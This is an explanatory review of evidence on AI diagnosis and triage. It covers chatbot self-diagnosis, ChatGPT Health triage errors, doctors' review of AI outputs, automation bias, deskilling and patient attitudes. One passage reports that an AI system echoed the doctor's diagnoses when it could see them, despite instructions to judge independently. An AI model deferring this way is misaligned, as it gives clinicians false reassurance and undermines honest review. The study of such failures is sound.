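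The AMIE study suggests that the problem can be reduced. Its patients described their own symptoms to an AI system that asked them for relevant details, and its list of possible diagnoses usually included the right one. Andrew Bean, quoted by Advisory Board (2026), asks whether it is "partly the model's responsibility to know what to ask". The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from better questions, a newer model or real symptoms. An experiment could measure this by giving patients in a waiting room either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to interview them.

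The three LLMs in the Oxford experiment were available in 2024, and developers have released much better ones since. But the older models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much. To get better results, newer models would have to be better at getting facts from users and explaining their conclusions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

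The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient, a common and cheap way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did, so a developer who relied on such a test could miss problems that real patients would have.

The experiment is better evidence that the public could not reliably diagnose themselves with the chatbots of 2024 than that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", a comment included in the University of Oxford's announcement of the results (2026). In an official diagnosis, the AI's answer would go into the record whether or not the patient recognised it as right, so the second drop in the table would matter less. The first drop would matter just as much, because the AI could still lack a fact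 it needed.

### Recognising an emergency

A wrong diagnosis can do the most harm when it leads someone who needs emergency treatment to stay home. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public that is meant, among other things, to suggest how soon a user should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The study used written cases instead of patients, but people normally receive this advice without a clinician reviewing it first.

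The researchers wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: go to the emergency department now, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, see a doctor within weeks, or stay at home and monitor the symptoms.

The 52% figure represents 33 mistakes in 64 answers, which covered only two illnesses. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In another test, on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health didn't underestimate the urgency in any of 128 answers. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but struggled with illnesses that were still getting worse.

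It also recommended unnecessary care, usually a routine doctor's appointment, in 65% of answers about cases that needed only monitoring at home. This is much safer than missing an emergency, but it would add work for clinics that are already short of doctors.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the 52% depends heavily on how the original researchers asked the question. They gave the basic versions of the same cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording and the answer format. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

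| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

When the models answered the patient-style messages in free text, they never told these patients to wait for days. They typically advised someone with signs of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if they couldn't test or the readings were high. The scale had no option for "today", so this advice was scored as "24 to 48 hours", which counted as a mistake. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

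This criticism is convincing enough that 52% shouldn't be cited as the share of emergencies that AI misses, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and they used one version of each case, while the original test used 16. Conditional advice also relies on patients to check the readings and act on them, and the Oxford participants often failed to use good information. An AI system with authority to decide would have to wait for the readings and then decide.

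The original test also revealed a failure unrelated to the four letters. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a message about a crisis line to people at risk of suicide. The message appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which a 27-year-old wrote about thinking of taking a lot of pills, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results. Those results did not reduce the danger, so a product with this fault could fail the patients who most need human help.

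Newer models still differ in how well they judge urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The ChatGPT Health test used different cases, so these lower error rates do not show that models have improved. Even an 8% rate would be alarming if nobody checked the answers.

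Human triage is also far from perfect. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two older AI models on about 1,500 children, using doctors' assessments as the standard. The nurses agreed with the doctors in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%, so whether AI outperformed the nurses depended on the model.

### Whether patients recover

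A better diagnosis should lead to better health, but few studies have followed patients long enough to check. One of the largest took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda and OpenAI developed a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Clinicians made every decision and could ignore the warnings.

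In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. When the clinics contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

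The more recent Kenyan trial, in which better diagnoses on paper made little difference to how often treatment failed, fits the same pattern. One likely reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If the true failure rates were 4.3% and 3.8%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Trials are rarely close to that size. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) notes that most clinical trials of AI are still small and run at a single centre.

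Researchers could get an answer from fewer patients by studying illnesses in which a missed diagnosis does serious harm, such as pneumonia in young children. They would also have to test AI alone, because in both Kenyan studies it only advised a clinician. Neither study can show what AI would do for people who have no clinician, the situation that supporters of autonomous AI most often describe.

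### Differences between groups of patients

An AI system can do well on average but badly for some groups of patients. The ChatGPT Health test found no statistically significant differences by race or sex, but it could easily have missed a real difference. The system underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Because there were few mistakes, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them.

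One of the ketoacidosis cases shows how hard such results are to interpret. With identical symptoms and blood tests, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. The gap could reflect serious discrimination, but if race made no difference, chance would still produce one at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues could have settled whether race mattered in this case by running it a few hundred more times, which is easy when the patients are fictional.

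Differences in accuracy between groups are much harder to detect with real patients. About a quarter of the patients in the AMIE study, roughly 25 people, were Black. If AMIE's list included the right diagnosis for 90% of them, it would miss the diagnosis for two or three, and one or two more misses could be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 90% accuracy in one group and 80% in another, researchers would need about 200 patients in each group.

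Older patients may also have more trouble with a system like AMIE. The supervising doctors noticed that older patients often took a long time to finish their chats because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. A voice interface could help with the typing, but not with the complicated histories.

The evidence is often weakest for the patients autonomous AI is supposed to help. A rural health centre without a doctor would see older people with several illnesses, people who speak little English, people who have only a phone, and some who should have gone straight to an emergency department. The AMIE study excluded three of these groups and included relatively few from the other.

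## Whether a human reviewer catches the AI's mistakes

The usual safeguard for all patients, including those AI serves badly, is a doctor who checks the AI's decisions. As the earlier example of a doctor reviewing 1,000 AI diagnoses showed, this check reduces errors only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* (called *w* earlier) is the share of its correct outputs that the doctor wrongly changes, then *e* × *c* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *o*. The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*.

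A reviewer who corrected 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly changed 3% of its correct outputs could lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer leaves errors in 6% of cases and introduces errors in another 2.7%, so the error rate falls to 8.7%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the same reviewer leaves errors in 3% and introduces them in another 2.85%, so the error rate rises to 5.85%.

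| AI's error rate | Error rate after this reviewer | Highest *o* at which review still helps, with *c* at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The more accurate the AI, the better the reviewer must be. A reviewer is useful only if *c* divided by *o* is larger than the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. That number is 9 for an AI system with a 10% error rate, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 13, so they stop being useful once the AI's error rate drops below about 7%.

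In practice *c* and *o* also change with the AI. A doctor who has learned that a system is nearly always right will probably change fewer of its outputs, which lowers both numbers. Working out the effect of review requires measuring what reviewers do as well as how accurate the AI is.

### The doctors at Cedars-Sinai

The study of 461 patients that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite against Wachter is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). The patients used Cedars-Sinai Connect, a video clinic in Los Angeles, mostly for coughs, sore throats and urinary symptoms. Before each visit, an AI system asked the patient about 25 questions, read their medical record, and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. One of 18 doctors then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. Other doctors later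 rated the AI's suggestions as optimal more often than the treating doctors' decisions, and as potentially harmful less often (2.8% against 4.6%).

The doctors in this study may never have seen the AI's suggestions. They had to scroll down the screen to find them, and the researchers don't know how often they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior researchers, called this "the major uncertainty of this study", according to ConsultantLive. The study therefore compares the AI's opinion with a doctor's opinion about the same patient. Only some of the doctors, if any, were reviewing the AI, so the study doesn't show that doctors made its decisions worse.

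The comparison still shows that a doctor who starts afresh and replaces the AI's decision with their own can leave patients worse off, even while correcting most of the AI's errors. If "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" ratings count as errors, the AI made an error in about 14% of visits and the doctors in about 21%. The doctors made an acceptable decision in about 60% of the visits where the AI made an error, which would be a high *c*, but they also made an error in about 18% of the visits where the AI's suggestion was acceptable.

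The AI and the doctor were both wrong in only about 5% of visits, so someone who could always tell which to believe would have had an error rate of about 5%, far lower than either had alone. The doctors were better at noticing when a patient's story had changed since the questionnaire and at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department. The AI was better at following guidelines and ordering the right tests. It did especially well on urinary symptoms, where the raters preferred its suggestions in 41% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 9%.

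These ratings warrant some caution. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and more than half of the cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed needed a third rater. K Health, which makes the AI system, paid for the study, and its employees did the rating.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure *c* more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

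Doctors offered the error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

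A simulation with American primary care doctors more closely resembles signing off an AI system's work. Twenty doctors each handled 18 patient messages for which an AI system had drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with these errors, which puts *c* at roughly 25% to 35%. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Medical Economics adds that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

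Radiologists also often fail to catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice the share of errors that the least experienced did, but they still missed more than half.

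In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an LLM's answers with the passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the LLM alone was right 87.5% of the time. If we treat the doctors as reviewers of the LLM's answers, they corrected about 34% of its errors and replaced about 10% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

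The table puts these results into the terms of the formula. The error rate for the mammograms is the one the researchers chose.

| Task and doctors | AI's error rate | *c* | *o* | Error rate with the doctor deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care by video | 14% | 60% | 18% | 21% |
| Skin disease questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% |
| Mammograms, least experienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
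| Mammograms, most experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |

The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, but only the most experienced radiologists improved on them, by about one percentage point. The doctors in all four rows gave their own answers, though, instead of approving or rejecting the AI's. A doctor who only has to press "approve" would probably change fewer correct outputs, and perhaps fewer wrong ones, as with the draft messages. The message study gives no figure for *o*, so we can't tell whether the doctors' corrections outweighed any mistakes they introduced.

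### Good advice that doctors ignore

The values of *o* in the table are high partly because doctors sometimes kept their own wrong answer when the AI offered the right one. In the skin disease study, this happened in 61 of the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the LLM was right. Doctors almost never changed a correct answer that the LLM agreed with.

A larger study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays found the same tendency, according to a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure, yet seeing its results did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists had given the AI's output too little weight, which he called automation neglect.

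Automation bias lowers *c* and automation neglect raises *o*, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. If a hospital warns its doctors that the AI makes mistakes, they may reject more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a rise in *o* only about one-nineteenth as large as the rise in *c* cancels the benefit.

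### Trials of doctors with AI since 2024

Much of this research responds to the surprising finding that doctors gained almost nothing from access to an AI that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to work through written cases with access to GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

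One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the AI. About a third had never used generative AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this by reusing the cases and scoring with a customised version of GPT-4. It diagnosed each case, compared its answer with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors averaged 82% or 85% with this version, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' scores when they used it. The better design therefore brought doctors close to the AI's score, but not above it.

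Other results since 2024 are similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. The doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The 106 experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite come from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs. They also found that the combination did not consistently outperform AI alone, but they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

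Doctors with AI now usually do better than doctors without it, so these trials are a good argument for giving doctors AI. They are a weaker argument for removing the doctor, because every case in the Goh and Everett trials came as a finished summary, and the doctors had no chance to add anything they might have learned from the patient.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots and other operators overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of this bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people must account for their decisions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, trainees and non-specialists accept wrong AI advice more often than specialists do, and people defer more when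 an output is harder to check. Clinics with no specialist have the most to gain from an AI system's specialist knowledge, but their staff are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Showing doctors the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably help them catch mistakes. In the skin disease study, the LLM gave a wrong answer in 48 cases where the doctor had started with the right one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited passages supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage did. A passage can be about the right disease and still not support the answer. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary citation quality. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise reports that revealing the LLM's reasoning did not undo the effect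 of a misleading answer. These findings weaken the case for the FDA's exemption for decision support, which assumes that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the software.

Reviewers also lack time. The raters in the Cedars-Sinai study spent about 20 minutes on each case, longer than the average visit of just under 18 minutes. If a proper check takes as long as seeing the patient, a clinic that saves doctors' time is probably not checking every case properly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make the reversals caused by wrong advice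 more frequent, but it made the pathologists' estimates less accurate when those reversals happened.

Rare errors are harder to watch for. In the experiments described above, the AI's advice was wrong in three of six cases, 12 of 40 and four of 18. If an AI system is instead wrong in 1% of cases and a doctor reviews 40 a day, the doctor will see about two errors a week among 198 correct diagnoses, with nothing to distinguish them. After a month of approving correct diagnoses, few people would read the next one as carefully as the first. The experiments may therefore overstate *c*. But the doctors in them knew that no patient would be harmed, and they may be more careful when one could be.

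Finally, doctors anchor on their own first view, meaning they adjust too little when new evidence contradicts it. A doctor who has already decided a patient has a virus may dismiss the AI's suggestion of pneumonia as another false alarm. Unlike automation bias, anchoring makes a reviewer less useful because the doctor rejects the AI's answer without weighing it.

Doctors in real clinics may be less easily swayed by AI than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers used a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not, and it did little better than guessing. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the result would look the same if they had largely ignored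 them.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistake only if they know enough to recognise it, and doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose that knowledge. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how this could happen with bone marrow samples. Pathologists learn to recognise abnormal cells by looking at thousands of them. If software does the routine counting, they see fewer cells, and after some years they may be unable to tell when the software has miscounted.

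The best-known evidence for deskilling is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, or about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations.

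*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution about this result because the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients examined without AI or the number of patients doctors had to see each day. The drop of six percentage points is large, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. A prospective trial, which follows doctors from the start, is a better test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have run one with doctors at different levels of experience, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

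The study also measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which is a slightly different skill from noticing what AI has missed. But the two skills must overlap, and even a modest decline in catching the AI's errors would matter. If the reviewer in the first example came to correct 30% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, review would lower a 10% error rate only to 9.7%. If *o* also rose from 3% to 4%, review would raise the error rate to 10.6%.

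Deskilling is a problem both for having a human review every case and for letting AI diagnose on its own. It makes per-case review a weaker safeguard the longer a hospital relies on it. It also makes autonomy harder to reverse, because if a hospital withdraws a faulty AI system after five years, its doctors may no longer be able to do the work as well as before.

### Where doctors and AI do better together

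Researchers in medical informatics long assumed that a person with a computer would outperform either alone, an idea that BMJ Digital Health & AI calls the field's "fundamental theorem". The evidence no longer supports this as a general rule, but it sometimes holds. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the review of 52 health care studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite. Some of the clinician-AI teams in those studies did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, though fewer did so than the reviewers had expected.

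Doctors can also be good at catching hallucinations, which are statements the AI has made up. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used Google's AMIE. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained a clinically significant hallucination, meaning one that could affect care. In one case, AMIE mentioned an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the patient's scan report. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The trial shows that AMIE helped the cardiologists and that they were useful reviewers, but it did not test AMIE alone, so it does not show that the two together did better than AMIE would have by itself.

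In the promising cases, the doctor has some way of finding out who is right. A cardiologist who doubts a statement about a scan can open the scan report, and a doctor on a video call can ask about a symptom that the patient left out of the questionnaire. But the doctors answering skin disease questions had only the text the LLM had, plus passages it had chosen. The doctor, the LLM or both were right in 94% of the answers, but the doctors chose the correct one only 83% of the time.

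Rajpurkar reported that AI helped radiologists most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and that low-confidence AI advice made their results worse. A doctor is more likely to improve on an AI system by examining the patient than by looking at the same photograph again.

### Designs that help

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, an obvious remedy for automation bias, did not lead to higher scores than showing them the AI's answer first in a study by Everett and colleagues. The 43 doctors assigned to answer first improved their scores by 6.8 percentage points after seeing the AI's answer. They finished at 82%, compared with 85% for the 27 assigned to see the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better,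 by 8.9 points.

Committing first therefore has less support than its popularity suggests, at least when the AI is more accurate than the doctors. It would probably help more where the AI's advice is often wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, but the trial did not test that. It also leaves a record of what each doctor thought unaided, which a hospital could use to work out *c* and *o* for its own doctors and to notice if their unaided diagnoses were getting worse.

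The trial also found that the AI tended to agree with the doctor when it could see the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Because this agreement gives doctors false reassurance, a simple remedy is to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

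Another design warns doctors when the AI's advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may prevent roughly half of that loss. However, if the other LLMs make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and may trust it even more.

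Rajpurkar proposes dividing the cases instead, so that AI decides those it is confident about and doctors take the rest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes taking over from an AI system at the limit of its ability as less demanding than detecting its errors. The arithmetic also supports dividing the cases. Suppose an AI system with a 5% error rate is confident about 80% of its cases and wrong in 2% of those, but wrong in 17% of the others. The table shows the results with the original reviewer, whose *c* is 40% and *o* is 3%.

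| What the doctor reviews | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Every case | 5.85% |
| Only the cases the AI is unsure about | 4.1% |

Reviewing a fifth of the cases would give better results than reviewing all of them and leave the doctor five times as long for each. But this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The Cedars-Sinai system already withheld its suggestions when it had low confidence in how urgently a patient needed care, whereas AMIE's high-confidence diagnoses were no more accurate than its low-confidence ones.

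Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating the easy cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones and erodes the expertise they need to handle them. A young doctor learns to recognize a dangerous headache partly by seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

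## How much patients' comfort should count

Patients may want a doctor to check an AI system's work even where the check adds more mistakes than it removes. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Only 3% were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. Another 47% would accept an AI diagnosis if a person did a final review, and 41% did not want AI to make diagnoses at all.

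*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the polling company Gallup and the health policy organisation West Health asked 5,330 adults a similar question. Of these adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, compared with 9% if no doctor reviewed them.

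| Survey and task | Accept AI if a person can review or overrule it | Accept AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: making a diagnosis | 50% | 3% |
| Pew: analysing medical scans | 66% | 6% |
| Pew: ordering prescription refills | 70% | 17% |
| Gallup: diagnosis or treatment decisions | 56% | 9% |
| Gallup: reviewing X-rays or MRI scans | 53% | 13% |
| Gallup: decisions about medication | 49% | 11% |

Pew's figures in the middle column include the people who would accept AI alone.

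Gallup also found that 52% were comfortable with a doctor reviewing the images and deciding with some help from AI, almost the same as the 53% who were comfortable with AI reviewing the images and a doctor able to overrule it. People seem to care more about whether a doctor can step in than about who decides first. A doctor who monitors a system from a distance can also overrule it, so Gallup's 56% does not clearly show that people want a doctor to review every case. Pew's "final review" is closer to per-case review. Neither organisation reported asking about arrangements in between, such as a doctor checking the case a week later.

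Answers also depend on the wording. When Pew asked the same people how they would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, without mentioning a review, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 30% said they would be comfortable. Since half were open to AI making a diagnosis, roughly a fifth of Americans must be open to it without feeling comfortable about it.

Doubts about accuracy explain only part of this reluctance. In Pew's survey, slightly more people expected AI to make diagnoses more accurate (29%) than less accurate (24%). But 47% thought it would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected an improvement.

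The published questions also omit the patient's alternatives. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI diagnosis might still accept one tonight if the alternative is waiting 31 days for an appointment. That is the average wait given in TechTarget's *Patients hide their AI use, but docs say they don't have to*, an article about a survey by Zocdoc, which sells appointment booking.

It is unclear whether people are becoming more comfortable with medical AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the Gallup results as a sign of growing comfort. But in a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026).

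Recent European evidence is much thinner. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, asked Germans about AI that suggests diagnoses to a doctor remotely advising an ambulance crew. Average agreement with statements in its favour was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the survey dates from 2023, and its 497 participants were volunteers recruited through websites, social media and flyers. The researchers also removed 15 people with outlying scores for acceptance, who were almost certainly opponents because the average was so close to the top of the scale.

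### What people already do

Many people who would not want an AI diagnosis ask a chatbot about their symptoms anyway. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that a quarter of American adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that a similar share, 27%, had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about physical conditions. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that a much higher share, 62%, use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. That may be a share of AI users only, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that half of chatbot users ask about the causes of symptoms.

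In a later poll of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

People don't need to trust a chatbot much to act on its answer. In another Gallup survey, only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. Yet they estimate that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a clinician after using AI this way.

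Some of these people had little choice. West Health reports that 32% of AI health users earning under $24,000 a year turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Hashem Zikry, the emergency doctor who also works for an AI care company, argued in the Los Angeles Times that Americans "are choosing between AI and nothing", but this is true of a minority. In KFF's first poll, the most common major reason for using AI was wanting an answer quickly, which 65% of AI health users gave. The cost of seeing a clinician was a major reason for 19%, and not having one or not getting an appointment was a major reason for 18%.

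The popularity of chatbots shows that people find it useful to ask them questions, but it doesn't show that people would accept an official diagnosis or a prescription from one.

### Why people resist a machine's diagnosis

The best-known explanation for resistance to medical AI is that people think a machine will treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge called this fear "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer, and described both as equally accurate. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with about 27% when a computer would. In further experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual than others resisted AI more.

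The resistance went away when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. All three results fit the explanation, since a doctor can presumably notice what is different about you. They also suggest that an AI system that asks detailed follow-up questions would meet less resistance than one that answers after a short form.

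Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same written medical advice and said it came from a doctor, AI, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. This was also true of advice attributed to a doctor working with AI, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a doctor's involvement removes the resistance. One possible reason is that readers could not tell how much the doctor had done.

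The same three researchers found a similar effect in 2025, when they showed more than 1,200 Americans advertisements for family doctors. People rated doctors who mentioned using AI as less competent and less trustworthy than those who did not.

All of these experiments except the stress assessment used imagined situations. They measure a first reaction, and someone who has waited a week for an antibiotic may react differently.

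### Trust in wrong answers

People can also trust AI advice too much when they don't know who wrote it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions from doctors and from an LLM. Doctors had sorted the LLM's answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They trusted even the LLM's inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice.

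So people mark down good advice because of its label and accept bad advice because it is well written, rather than judging whether it is right. Participants in the Oxford experiment had similar trouble, doing barely better than chance at picking the correct conditions from a chatbot's suggestions.

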